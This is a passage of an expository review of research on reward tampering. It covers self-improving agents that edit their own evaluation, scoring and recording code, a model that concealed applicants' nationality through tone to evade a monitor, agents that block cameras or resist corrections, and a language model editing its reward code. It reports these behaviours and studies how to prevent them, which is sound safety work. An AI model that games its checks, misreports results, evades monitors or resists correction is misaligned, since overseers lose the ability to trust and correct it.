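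Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their objective is conservative. They suggest that if no action is acceptable to every version of a person, designers should consider whether to build the system at all. Their small constructed examples show that each objective can fail, but don't measure how often it would. Although real designers know much less, the paper assumes that the designer knows every possible set of preferences and how each one arises, so the difficulty of choosing an objective doesn't come from a lack of data about the person.

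Adding θ to the state doesn't help either. As with the switches in the sorting yard, the model then has a fixed description of everything that can happen, but this doesn't settle which outcomes are good. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers also fit a different story, in which the influence on Bob seems desirable. Armstrong made a similar point about the inspector, but in that example the people who built the AI had a settled goal, whereas here the goal belongs to someone the agent is changing.

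### Limiting influence instead of forbidding it

Kanwal and Tran reply to Carroll and colleagues that a safeguard that usually recommends inaction is little use, since systems that people use every day will influence them anyway. They propose that a system should try to improve a person's well-being over time, within limits on how it may change that person. The changes should leave the person's preferences coherent and should be ones the person endorses on reflection. They also want the person's views to stay grounded in evidence and free from manipulation.

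Their condition of "inner coherence" shows how such a limit might work. They divide preferences into layers: immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. At each step, a measure D_coh records how far the layers recommend different actions. The total over the whole interaction must stay below a tolerance:

Σ γᵗ D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε_coh

The designer can use the factor γ to give later conflicts less weight. An assistant that keeps tempting someone away from a career they value would increase the total and eventually exceed the limit.

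Bob is a difficult case for this condition. Once he has become a conspiracy theorist, his wants, goals and values may agree perfectly. He may also pass the condition of reflective endorsement, which Kanwal and Tran assess from the preferences the person has at the end. The requirement that views stay grounded in evidence would then have to exclude him. It plausibly could, because conspiracy theories are often demonstrably false. But this requirement would help less if an assistant had made Bob more ambitious or less patient, because neither change has to involve a false belief.

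A limit on inner conflict could also rule out good influence. A student who meets a serious objection to their beliefs may feel torn for months. The designer would have to set ε_coh high enough to allow this and low enough to prevent harmful conflict, and Kanwal and Tran describe their proposal as a sketch that doesn't yet include a way to do this. Still, it has one clear advantage over a list of protected objects, because it limits how the agent may change a person, while a list could only forbid any change.

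Some designers try, for example with path-specific objectives, to let an agent affect people without giving it any reason to change their preferences. Someone must still specify which effects count as part of the task.

### Agents that edit their own evaluation code

Software is an easier case to inspect than a person's mind. A language model usually works inside a harness, the surrounding program that calls the model, gives it tools, and manages its memory. Self-improving agents edit this harness to perform better. They propose a change, run the new variant on some tasks, score it, and keep the variants that do well. The editable code can include the code that produces and records the scores, so forbidding the agent to edit that code would rule out some of the improvements it is meant to make.

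*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) classifies harmful edits by where they occur and what they break. It sorts harness code into five roles. Execution code runs a variant, and evaluation code turns its outputs into scores. Selection code decides which variants to keep, recording code stores versions and results, and propagation code passes material on to later rounds.

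An edit to any of these can be an improvement. Wang and colleagues count an edit as tampering if it violates any of seven obligations. The conditions below are shortened from theirs, and the examples are invented.

| Obligation | Condition that must hold | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it | Scoring answers by their length and reporting this as accuracy |
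| Representational fidelity | A record matches what it represents | Saving a score of 0.6 as 1.0 |
| Procedural integrity | A computation or decision follows the procedure that governs it | Choosing a winner before the required number of trials |
| Authorisation and access boundaries | Actions and resources stay within what is permitted | Reading the hidden answers |
| Protected artifact and state integrity | Protected objects keep their required contents | Rewriting a test that must stay fixed |
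| Provenance and source attribution | Each item is linked to its true source and version | Crediting a new variant with an old variant's result |
| Required-set completeness | Every required item is present | Leaving failed tasks out of the average |

Wang and colleagues designed both classifications so that an auditor can apply them by comparing the code before and after a change. Neither depends on what the model intended or whether the edit raised its score. This makes auditing easier, but an honest programming mistake can count as tampering. An agent that links a result to the wrong version breaks the provenance obligation even if it did so by accident.

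To test auditors, Wang and colleagues had a language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, insert pairs of edits into recorded changes from three self-improving systems. Both edits in a pair change the same location and appear to serve the same purpose, but only one violates an obligation. For example, one edit to the line that saves a score might round it to four decimal places, while the other replaces it with 1.0. An auditor that flagged every edit to that line would be wrong about half the time.

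The test contained 1,765 classification samples, in which the auditor had to decide whether an edit was tampering. Random guessing scored 49.6%. Eight language models that received only instructions scored between 53.7% and 90.4%, and Claude Opus 5 scored highest. A simple classifier that learned from the words in the code scored 56.2%, which suggests that the high-scoring models relied on more than suspicious vocabulary.

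They were worse at explaining their verdicts. In the classification task, none of the eight models named the correct obligation more than 52.3% of the time, partly because a missed edit also counted as a wrong explanation. The models also had more trouble finding tampering when they weren't told where to look, locating between 24.8% and 86.7% of the inserted violations.

These results are good evidence that a capable model can often distinguish two edits at the same location by what they do. They are weaker evidence about real tampering, because a model wrote the violations on request and people checked only a subset of the data.

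Wang and colleagues then used GPT 5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, to audit published runs. ADAS searches for new agent designs, AFlow searches for better workflows, and DGM and HyperAgents develop agents that modify their own code. ScientistOne, an automated research system, edits its workspace and shared settings but doesn't develop its own harness.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration |
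|---|---|---|
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 |

The findings were spread across the harness, so protecting only the scoring program would have missed many of them. In HyperAgents, 59% concerned evaluation code, but in ADAS the largest share, 42%, concerned the code that runs the variants. In DGM, 30% concerned recording. The final best agents had an average of 5.2 findings in HyperAgents and 3.5 in DGM, and some of these dated from the first ten iterations of runs that lasted 80 to 100.

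The reported rates are uncertain. The study is a preprint, the real runs have no verified labels, and every rate comes from one fallible auditor. In the test with inserted edits, Luna found 74.9% of the violations and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. That false-flag rate is per edit, but the reported rates are per iteration. If each clean iteration contained three harmless edits and Luna's errors were independent, Luna would wrongly flag about 18% of clean iterations, roughly equal to the rate reported for AFlow. With ten harmless edits per iteration, it would wrongly flag about 48%.

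The true rates could also be higher, because Luna misses some violations. The harmless edits in the test were designed to resemble tampering, so ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of Luna's findings by hand, but that doesn't establish how many of the findings in the table are correct. The 84.6% figure isn't a measured frequency of cheating, but the differences between systems are large enough to be worth investigating.

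The matched edits show that location can't decide whether an edit is tampering. Obligations do better, since they separate the rounded score from the false one and would separate the two repairs to the test for 0.3. But the seven obligations are incomplete until someone specifies the permitted resources, protected objects, required items and governing procedures they refer to, and the code doesn't always reveal what these are. Suppose an agent changes its harness so that each variant gets three attempts at a task and keeps its best result. This is a legitimate improvement if the rules of the run allow three attempts, but if they allow only one, it breaks the procedure and inflates the score. An auditor can't tell which is the case without seeing the rules.

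## Whether an agent can be designed safely without a settled line

Designers could avoid disputes over what counts as tampering by building an agent that gains nothing from tampering. Everitt and colleagues describe several such designs. Soon after their paper appeared, two researchers disagreed online about how much the designs depend on the paper's labels.

Charlie Steiner objected that the paper's model cleanly separates actions that affect the agent's goal from all others, when the goal-affecting actions are really a messy subset of the actions that affect the world. He thought the right answer was probably sophisticated common sense, although a partial solution would still be progress.

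Tom Everitt replied that the agent in the model chooses from its available actions, which change the environment and somehow lead to reward. Researchers label one part of the environment "reward function" and another part "state" so that they can analyse which effects they want the agent to use. The agent only needs to be able to query its reward function, which means giving the function a description of a situation and reading off the reward.

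If Everitt is right, a designer could build a safe agent without first settling where the reward system ends. Checking this requires identifying what the designer still has to mark off in each design.

### Planning with the present reward function

A standard agent at step k chooses actions to maximise

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

where the sum runs over all later steps t. The agent can therefore gain by changing the settings. According to Everitt and colleagues, Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to meet this problem, in 2007, while designing programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. His solution was to have the agent simulate possible futures and score them all with the reward function it has now:

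Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. The agent no longer gains by giving itself a more generous reward function, because the new function doesn't score the plan. It can't change Θₖ either, because those settings were in place before it acted.

In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, a standard agent sets both tiles to +1 and gathers everything, for 3 points a step. Scored with the starting settings (−1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks), the same plan is worth only 1 point a step, and gathering just the rocks is worth 2. An agent that scores its plans with the starting settings therefore has no reason to change the tiles.

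However, the agent makes a new plan at every step, using the settings it has at that point. If the user corrects the settings halfway through, the agent may push rocks into the goal area and later push them out again. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency, and they describe two versions of the agent that deal with it differently.

The TI-considering version predicts that new settings will change its later decisions. Those decisions score poorly under its current settings, so it tries to keep the settings as they are. In the grid, it avoids both the tiles and the user, and gathers rocks. This version therefore has no incentive to rewrite the reward function, but it still has an incentive to block corrections, which is also tampering.

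The TI-ignoring version plans as if its present settings would govern all its later decisions. The idea comes from Orseau and Armstrong's (2016) work on agents that don't resist interruption. In the grid, this agent has no reason to avoid the user, so it passes the user, receives the corrected settings and gathers diamonds. It has no reason to seek the user out either, so if the user were in a far corner, the agent would gather the rocks and never receive the correction.

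Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the versions depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. The learning algorithm may also affect which version a designer gets. They suggest that some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions it actually takes next, may be naturally TI-considering, while Q-learning, which assumes that the best action will follow, may be naturally TI-ignoring.

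Neither version requires anyone to list the ways of reaching the tiles, which supports Everitt's reply. But an agent in the grid could query either the reward function R(·; Θₖ), which holds the tiles at their present values, or the fixed function r, which treats the tiles as part of the board. An agent that plans with r flips the diamond tile, just as a standard agent would.

In the sorting yard, where the tiles are switches that open loading bays, the owner wants an agent that plans with r. An agent that planned with the switches fixed at their present values would predict no benefit from opening a closed bay. So someone has to choose which object the agent queries and holds fixed. This takes little work if the object is a program in a known file, and much less than sorting every action by whether it affects the goal.

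### Three assumptions behind the guarantee

Everitt and colleagues can show that current-RF agents have no incentive to rewrite their reward function only by assuming that certain arrows are missing from the causal diagram.

They assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This assumption fails if others can read the function. Suppose a warehouse will share its stock only with trading agents whose reward programs favour honest dealing. An agent that wants the stock would gain by rewriting its reward program, even when it judges the result by the old program.

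They also assume that the reward function is uninformative about how the world will develop. Without this assumption, a TI-considering agent might alter the function to learn something useful from the user's reaction. For example, a delivery robot could corrupt its program and wait for the engineers to arrive to see which entrance they use. A TI-ignoring agent doesn't need this assumption, because it plans as if it would never observe later versions of its reward function.

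The remaining assumption is that the reward function is state-based, meaning that the reward for a given moment depends on the state at that moment and not on the reward settings at that moment. An engineer could violate this assumption by adding a safeguard that subtracts 100 points for every future step at which the stored program differs from today's version. The safeguard would discourage sabotage, but it would also give both versions of the agent a reason to block the manufacturer's next update.

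Everitt and colleagues accept that many real systems won't fully satisfy these assumptions, and recommend judging case by case. But nobody can check whether the reward function affects the state without first saying which parts of the system belong to each. So although an agent may be able to run without this distinction, its designers need it to know whether the guarantee applies.

### What the agent cannot query

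An agent can run a copy of a reward program on thousands of imagined situations, but it can't do this with a human judge. To plan with a person's present judgement, it would have to ask the person to rate each imagined future, and the questions could change the person's views. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues suggest training a model of the user's preferences, freezing it and using it to reward the agent. The agent can query the model freely and gains nothing by changing the user. But the frozen model keeps any mistakes it had, and it may serve someone like Derek, the unhappy poet, badly.

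Sensors are a harder problem. A cleaning robot that uses current-RF planning scores each plan by applying its current reward program to the images it predicts its camera will show. If a plan includes taping a picture of a clean floor over the lens, the predicted images show a clean floor, and the unaltered program gives the plan the maximum reward. Current-RF planning therefore does nothing to prevent input tampering.

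The same remedy would require the robot to work out what image an imagined room would produce if the relation between room and image stayed as it is now. The robot could do this only with a simulator, and whoever built the simulator would have to decide which features of the room it should track.

Everitt and colleagues consider giving the reward function the full history of actions and observations instead. It could then reward the agent only for following one policy known to do the task. In the grid with fake diamonds, the agent would earn its reward by moving one step up, then one step right, and stopping. The designer wouldn't need to say what counts as tampering, but would already have to know the solution and could program it directly.

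### Rewarding what the agent believes

Bill Hibbard proposed a more practical remedy for input tampering, which is to reward the agent according to its beliefs about the world and use its observations only to keep those beliefs accurate. In Hibbard (2013), *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he compares this with his own reasons for not taking methamphetamine. He predicts from his model of the world that addiction would damage his health and relationships, and he cares about those now.

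Suppose the agent in the grid fills its view with four fake diamonds and walks to an empty goal area. A reward function based on the image counts four diamonds. If the agent remembers adding the fakes, it believes the goal area is empty, so a reward function based on its beliefs counts none.

The design relies on the agent having learned to keep track of the real diamonds. Everitt and colleagues explain that training a model to predict future observations encourages this, because the agent can clear the fakes and see the real objects again. If no later observation could reveal where the diamonds were, training would not encourage the model to represent their positions. Hibbard accepts that the agent needs an accurate model, but argues that an inaccurate one causes simpler failures than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying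 to dry their hair.

The reward function also has to interpret the beliefs correctly. In Everitt and colleagues' example, one model represents 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). If further training turns the first model into the second, the same reward function encourages the opposite behaviour. A TI-considering agent may therefore try to preserve its predictive model, whereas a TI-ignoring one has no incentive to influence it.

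So the designer has to find the part of the agent's internal state that represents the task, instead of having to say what counts as covering a lens. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* warns that this may be very hard if the agent represents the world in a form its designers can't read, as a neural network does.

### Learning what the user intended

Another approach removes the stored reward function from the agent's objective. A direct learning agent tries to maximise the intended reward, R(Sₜ; Θ*), without knowing Θ*. It starts with a probability for each possible Θ* and updates these probabilities when the user gives it information. The approach assumes that the user's intentions are fixed, so the agent cannot change Θ*. Carroll and colleagues reject this assumption. Under adapted versions of the three assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence the information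 the user gives is to make it more informative. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, an agent that knows it can trust the user will visit the user as soon as possible.

To learn from the user, the agent needs a rule for how likely each message would be if the user wanted rocks, and how likely if the user wanted diamonds. The agent never observes Θ*, so it can't learn this rule from experience, and the designer has to supply it.

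Suppose an agent thinks that rocks and diamonds are equally likely, and the designer's rule treats messages as correct 90% of the time. After the message "rocks", the agent is 90% confident in rocks. But if the agent produced the message itself by driving over the user's keyboard, the message provides no evidence, and the agent's confidence should stay at 50%. A rule that gets both cases right has to distinguish between information from the user and information the agent has corrupted. One proposal derives the rule from the assumption that users act roughly rationally to get what they want. Everitt and colleagues point out that this assumption doesn't describe corrupted data.

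Armstrong and colleagues (2020) call a learning process "uninfluenceable" if its conclusion about the reward function doesn't depend on the agent's actions. An agent with such a process can still learn faster or slower, but it can't steer the process towards a reward function that is easy to satisfy. Everitt and colleagues define the property as the expected result being the same whatever the agent does.

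In a comment, Ryan Carey suggested that uninfluenceability requires the agent to have no effect in any individual case, and that a weaker property requires only that it have no effect on average. Suppose half of a robot's users want tea and half want coffee, and the robot tosses a coin instead of asking. The weaker property permits this because the robot still concludes "tea" half the time, but uninfluenceability doesn't, because the robot now gets half of its users wrong.

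Carey was replying to Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), which translates between Armstrong's model and Everitt's. Everitt's model divides each observation into a state, which the reward function evaluates, and data, from which the agent learns what the reward function is. In Armstrong's model, a rule assigns probabilities to reward functions given the entire history of actions and observations, without dividing the observations. To the agent, the user's intention is just part of the environment. Since the rule contains the same information as the learning process in Everitt's model, a designer who doesn't label the data still has to decide, when writing the rule, what counts as evidence of the user's wishes.

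*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* gets closer to doing without labels. Its agent makes two forecasts for each state s. B(r | s) is the probability that it will observe reward r, and C(r | s) is the probability that the true utility function, which plays the part of the intended reward function, gives r. The agent may take an action only if, in every state that might result,

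B(r | s) = C(r | s)

Suppose a chess program assigns equal probability to an unfamiliar position being a win, worth 1, or a loss, worth −1. If it rigs its sensor to report a win, B assigns a probability of nearly 100% to a reward of 1, while C still assigns 50%. This mismatch rules out the action, even though nobody labeled rigging the sensor as cheating.

The paper compares this with looking in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change one's opinion about whether there is milk inside, but seeing milk should. Holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes breaks this rule, because one knows beforehand what one will see.

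This comes close to meeting Steiner's objection, because the test uses only the agent's own forecasts. But the designer has to supply C and make it agree with B whenever the sensor is working. If C wrongly rated almost every position a win, both forecasts would be near 100% for the rigged sensor and the program could take the action. The paper leaves open how to specify C robustly.

An agent can work out what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed policy, π_safe, instead of estimating what the user intended. The designer chooses π_safe because it barely influences the user. The agent then maximises that counterfactual reward function in the actual world. In the grid, π_safe could be to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds.

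This avoids the problem of the 90% rule, because the agent can learn from experience how users update reward functions, provided users would update them the same way under π_safe. But the agent may ignore a genuine correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. Suppose a robot scratches the floor and its owner adds a penalty for scratches. If π_safe is to stand still, the owner would have seen no scratches under it and added no penalty, so the robot ignores the penalty and keeps scratching. Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process, so that it doesn't resist when the user replaces a process that works badly.

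### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

The designs so far change what an agent plans for. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) changes how it collects feedback. A person rates possible actions, taking their long-term consequences into account, so the agent only needs to choose the action with the highest rating now. In ordinary training, the agent takes an action and then reads its rating, which the action may already have corrupted. Under decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks for a rating of the other, and learns only from that rating.

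Suppose the person rates picking an apple at 1 and knocking over the rating device at 0, but knocking it over adds 10 to the next rating. In ordinary training, the agent receives 1 for picking the apple and 10 for knocking over the device. Now suppose the agent chooses the action it takes independently of the action it asks about, and takes each action half the time. Knocking over the device then adds an average of 5 to the ratings for both actions. The average ratings are 6 for picking the apple and 5 for knocking over the device, so the agent learns to prefer the apple.

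The method works here because the corruption adds the same amount to every rating. Uesato and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the expected update for one of their two algorithms is the same as with uncorrupted feedback. They tested the method in REALab, on the task with apples and movable register blocks, and counted an episode as tampering if the reading was ever wrong by more than 10.

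| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, without decoupling | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the blocks cannot affect | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from switching to approval, and decoupling removed much of the tampering that remained. These results are averages over only two training runs for most methods, on one simulated task. The detector, trained on labelled examples, caught every episode of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. In this test, the detector worked worse than removing the incentive to tamper.

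Uesato and colleagues concede that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the rating specifically for questions about themselves. For instance, an assistant might persuade its user that persuading users is excellent. In the example, suppose the knock adds 10 to the rating only when the agent asks about knocking. If the agent knocks with probability p, knocking gets an average rating of 10p, while the apple still gets 1. Training then favours knocking when p is above 10% and discourages it when p is lower. Uesato and colleagues similarly suspect that the method can still work if self-aggrandizing actions are unlikely enough.

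Neither the designer nor the person who gives the ratings has to mark which actions count as tampering. But the rater has to accurately judge actions that nobody carried out.

### Tests on language models

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a related design on language models. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. At each step, the agent maximises

r_I + r_A

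where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Rewards from later steps don't count. Filan (2025), who interviewed one of the researchers, David Lindner, explains the method as optimising each action against a human's sense of whether it is generally good.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. It received reward first for valid, correct tests and then for code that passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but very easy tests, followed by bad code that passed them. With MONA, the reward for passing couldn't influence how the model wrote its tests. The model trained this way received less reward in training, but its code did better on high-quality tests it had not seen.

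In another experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten version. The researchers generated the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through tone, for instance by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications. The model trained with MONA was unaffected by this change and scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

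The researchers also used a small grid in which a camera ends the episode when a block falls into a hole. An agent that planned many steps ahead blocked the camera's view and pushed in two blocks, but the MONA agent did not.

The overseer in these experiments didn't have to recognise the hack. But the approval must not depend on what happens after the action. When the researchers based approval on the result a frozen copy of the model got from the rewritten application, the model went back to hiding the applicant's nationality in the rewrite. The designer also has to decide what counts as one step. If the model wrote its tests and its code in a single step, easy tests would raise the immediate reward and MONA wouldn't discourage them. Even with short steps, the agent has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action.

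Farquhar and colleagues built these settings so that hacking would increase the agent's reward, and the language tasks had only two steps. In the programming task, they also told the model to be a bad programmer, so that training would have something to improve. The experiments therefore show that MONA can prevent some multi-step hacks, but not how well it would work on long, realistic tasks. An agent trained with MONA also won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems.

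### Marking the delicate parts of the world

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) ask the designer to draw an explicit line between a robust part of the state and a "delicate" part, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A user's political beliefs or the stored reward function might be delicate. The designer then estimates how the delicate part would develop by default, and the agent scores its plans as if the delicate part will develop that way whatever the agent does.

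In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way, beside a river. A standard agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. If the designers mark the person's position as delicate, the agent evaluates the short route as if the person were still there, so it takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent uses the short route. It has no reason to move the person, and it doesn't try to keep them in place.

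Several other designs are special cases of this one. Current-RF planning holds the delicate part, the reward function, at its present value. Counterfactual reward functions and decoupled approval let it develop under a policy that the agent's present action can't affect. Seen this way, each design relies on someone marking a delicate part of the state, which weakens the claim that the labels are needed only for analysis. Everitt, who co-wrote this paper, made that claim to Steiner. He was still right that nobody has to sort the agent's actions, because the designer marks part of the state and the agent works out which actions affect it.

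Marking the right part as delicate may not be enough to make an agent safe. Farquhar and colleagues point out that removing the incentive to influence that part works only if the part is also stable, meaning that unmotivated influence is unlikely to do harm. They tested this in a simulated recommender system where users grow more interested in whatever they see. Marking users' preferences as delicate slowed their drift with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues treat proving that a system is stable as an open problem.

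None of these designs needs a complete list of forbidden actions, but the designer still has to get something else right.

| Design | What the designer must mark or supply | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Current-RF planning, TI-considering | The reward function to query and hold fixed | The agent protects a faulty reward function from correction |
| Current-RF planning, TI-ignoring | The same | The agent tampers with anything left out, such as the camera |
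| Direct learning | How the user's information relates to what they want | The agent ignores real corrections or trusts corrupted ones |
| Matching two forecasts | The probability of each possible utility function | The agent may rig its sensor, or reject honest actions |
| Counterfactual reward function | A safe policy, and the reward function it would affect | The agent adopts a manipulated goal or ignores new corrections |
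| Belief-based rewards | The part of the agent's beliefs that represents the task | The agent earns reward for beliefs that the reward function misreads |
| Decoupled approval | A feedback channel where corruption affects all ratings equally | Training reinforces actions that raise their own ratings |
| MONA | The size of a step, and approval that is independent of outcomes | Hacks fit inside one step, or return through the approval |
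| Path-specific objectives | The delicate part of the state and its default course | The agent exploits what was left out, or neglects part of its task |

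## Whether trained agents aim at the reward system at all

Most of the designs in the previous section, and the argument about the box and the camera, assume an agent that would pursue observed reward if nobody stopped it. In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce such agents. If he is right, the line between reward system and environment matters more for what training strengthens in an agent than for what the agent seeks.

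### What reward does to the agent

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. A cleaning robot of this kind would choose a dirty floor and full points over a clean floor and no points. Turner doubts that training usually produces such agents.

He has in mind mainly policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms that developers often use to train language models. In the simplest version, an agent with adjustable parameters θ takes action a in state s, receives reward R, and changes its parameters as follows:

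θ ← θ + α R ∇ log π_θ(a | s)

The term ∇ log π_θ(a | s) is the direction of change that makes the action just taken more likely, and α sets the step size. R only scales that step. The policy doesn't have to represent, predict or want R for the update to work.

Turner gives the example of someone who eats pizza with friends. The brain's learning process strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as "the shop is nearby" or "the evening will be fun". If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would grow stronger too, but reward doesn't create thoughts about reward. Similarly, a robot that earns points for binning rubbish has mostly been recognising and grasping rubbish when the points arrive.

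Suppose the robot later discovers a button that delivers its reward. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but Turner asks why the robot would want that, since its training strengthened motives that concern rubbish. The robot can also foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that neglects rubbish, which gives it a reason to stay away. A TI-considering agent protects its reward function for much the same reason. Turner thinks this is also why most people who understand addictive drugs don't take them.

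One objection is that some algorithms are proven to converge on the policy with the most reward, so the agent must end up pressing the button if that yields the most reward. But the proofs assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and a robot that did so in the real world would soon destroy itself. A robot with a one-in-a-million chance of pressing the button at each step has only about a 1% chance of pressing it at least once in 10,000 steps, and if it never presses the button, no update reinforces pressing it.

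Another objection is that training keeps the policies that score well, so it must select for agents that want to score well. Turner replies that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals whose goal is reproductive success. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns points only by reaching a box, and the box is the only red object in the room, training favours seeking red objects as strongly as seeking points.

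Turner also argues that a reward function is a schedule for strengthening some tendencies and weakening others, not a statement of how good each outcome is. On this view, designers should ask what tendencies a given reward will build into the agent instead of looking for a reward that would be safe to maximise. Much of the analysis of tampering incentives would then be irrelevant to trained agents, because it assumes an agent that maximises reward.

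The line would still matter during training. Suppose a cleaning robot accidentally knocks its camera askew and gets full reward for a dirty floor. The update strengthens whatever led to the knock, and after enough such accidents the robot knocks cameras habitually, without ever having wanted reward. So the designer has to know which ways of getting reward count as doing the task, to avoid rewarding the others. Turner himself advises keeping the reward button away from an AI until it can foresee what pressing the button would do to the AI.

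He doesn't claim that reward optimisers are impossible. AIXI maximises reward by construction, and he accepts that some people care about pleasure for its own sake.

### Why training might still produce a reward seeker

Critics point out that Turner's argument applies less well to agents that plan by searching for actions with high predicted reward, because the designer has made reward the target of the search. Some of the disagreement is also about the meaning of "the agent", which may refer to the training algorithm or to the policy it produces. The algorithm can optimize for reward while the policy aims at something else.

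The reply to the selection argument is weaker when the reward is faulty. Turner's red box always coincides with the reward. Suppose instead that 50 of 1,000 training tasks have a faulty scorer, which gives the point only for a wrong answer. An agent that tries to answer every task correctly earns 950 points, and one that works out what each scorer rewards earns all 1,000. Training then favours the second agent, provided there is already some tendency to think about the scorer that training can strengthen.

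A wide range of tasks may have the same effect. Solving mazes and writing sonnets take different skills, but attention to the scorer helps an agent with both. Turner raised this possibility himself. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) goes further and claims that a model trained on harmless-looking shortcuts can learn to treat its evaluator as an object separate from the task.

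Turner later gave up one of his 2022 assumptions, that an agent couldn't think about reward early in its training, when its main motives were forming. Language models are trained on text about reward, graders and cheating before their reinforcement learning begins. Some direct evidence that such text matters comes from *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, in which Hu, Wright and colleagues report that training a model on documents that discuss its tendency to reward hack, without demonstrating any hack, can increase or decrease its hacking. They describe the work as preliminary.

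Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he used to, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. He says that to prove him wrong, a model would have to choose reward without task completion more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and act on the reward signal itself, for example by altering stored values or deceiving whoever assigns the reward. Finding an unintended solution that the scorer accepts wouldn't count.

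This excludes most of what people call reward hacking in language models. A model that writes the expected answers into its program so that the tests pass has gamed the specification, but it might have done so from habit. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that a tracker run by the security company Gray Swan recorded reward hacking rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates don't show whether a model aims for a high score or has learned to cut corners.

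### From flattery to the reward code

The best-known early experiment on tampering by language models is by Denison and colleagues at Anthropic. They presented it in 2024 as a controlled test of whether gaming a specification can in principle develop into something more serious. They trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to code that appeared to compute its reward. Nothing in its training had rewarded editing that code.

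The model edited its reward code in fewer than 50 of about 33,000 trials, or under 0.2%. A comparison model that hadn't been through the training series never did so in 100,000 trials, so the series seems to have made tampering more likely, although it remained very rare. Turner regards the low rate as support for his prediction, since the model had a clear opportunity to tamper and almost never did. But the researchers had not rewarded tampering itself. The experiment measures how far easier kinds of gaming spread, so it leaves open what a model would do after being rewarded for tampering a few times.

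Critics also objected that the final task was confusing. According to the prompt, the model's rewards came from a preference model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer, but the code the model could see didn't use one. The model was also asked how many training episodes had taken place, which it couldn't find out.

In one published sample, the model set its reward to 10 and wrote that this should raise its score in the next episode. In another, it found a function that returned −10, connected what it took to be a real preference model, and wrote that the agent could now learn from real feedback. The second edit looks like an attempted repair, but a count of edits to the reward code includes both unless someone has specified which changes to a broken reward function are allowed.

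In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (October 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. Three authors independently rated whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole property, and would generalise to real use. Uuk and colleagues judge reward hacking "weakly plausible" as a route to loss of control. The evidence includes a spread from simple gaming to direct tampering that survives standard countermeasures, but the base rates are low, and nobody has confirmed that the behaviour arises under natural conditions.

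"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. Uuk and colleagues note that the systems they cover are a generation behind the newest. Their verdict therefore applies better to the 2024 experiment, which showed that the behaviour can occur, than to current models.

### Watering tomatoes without knowing the task

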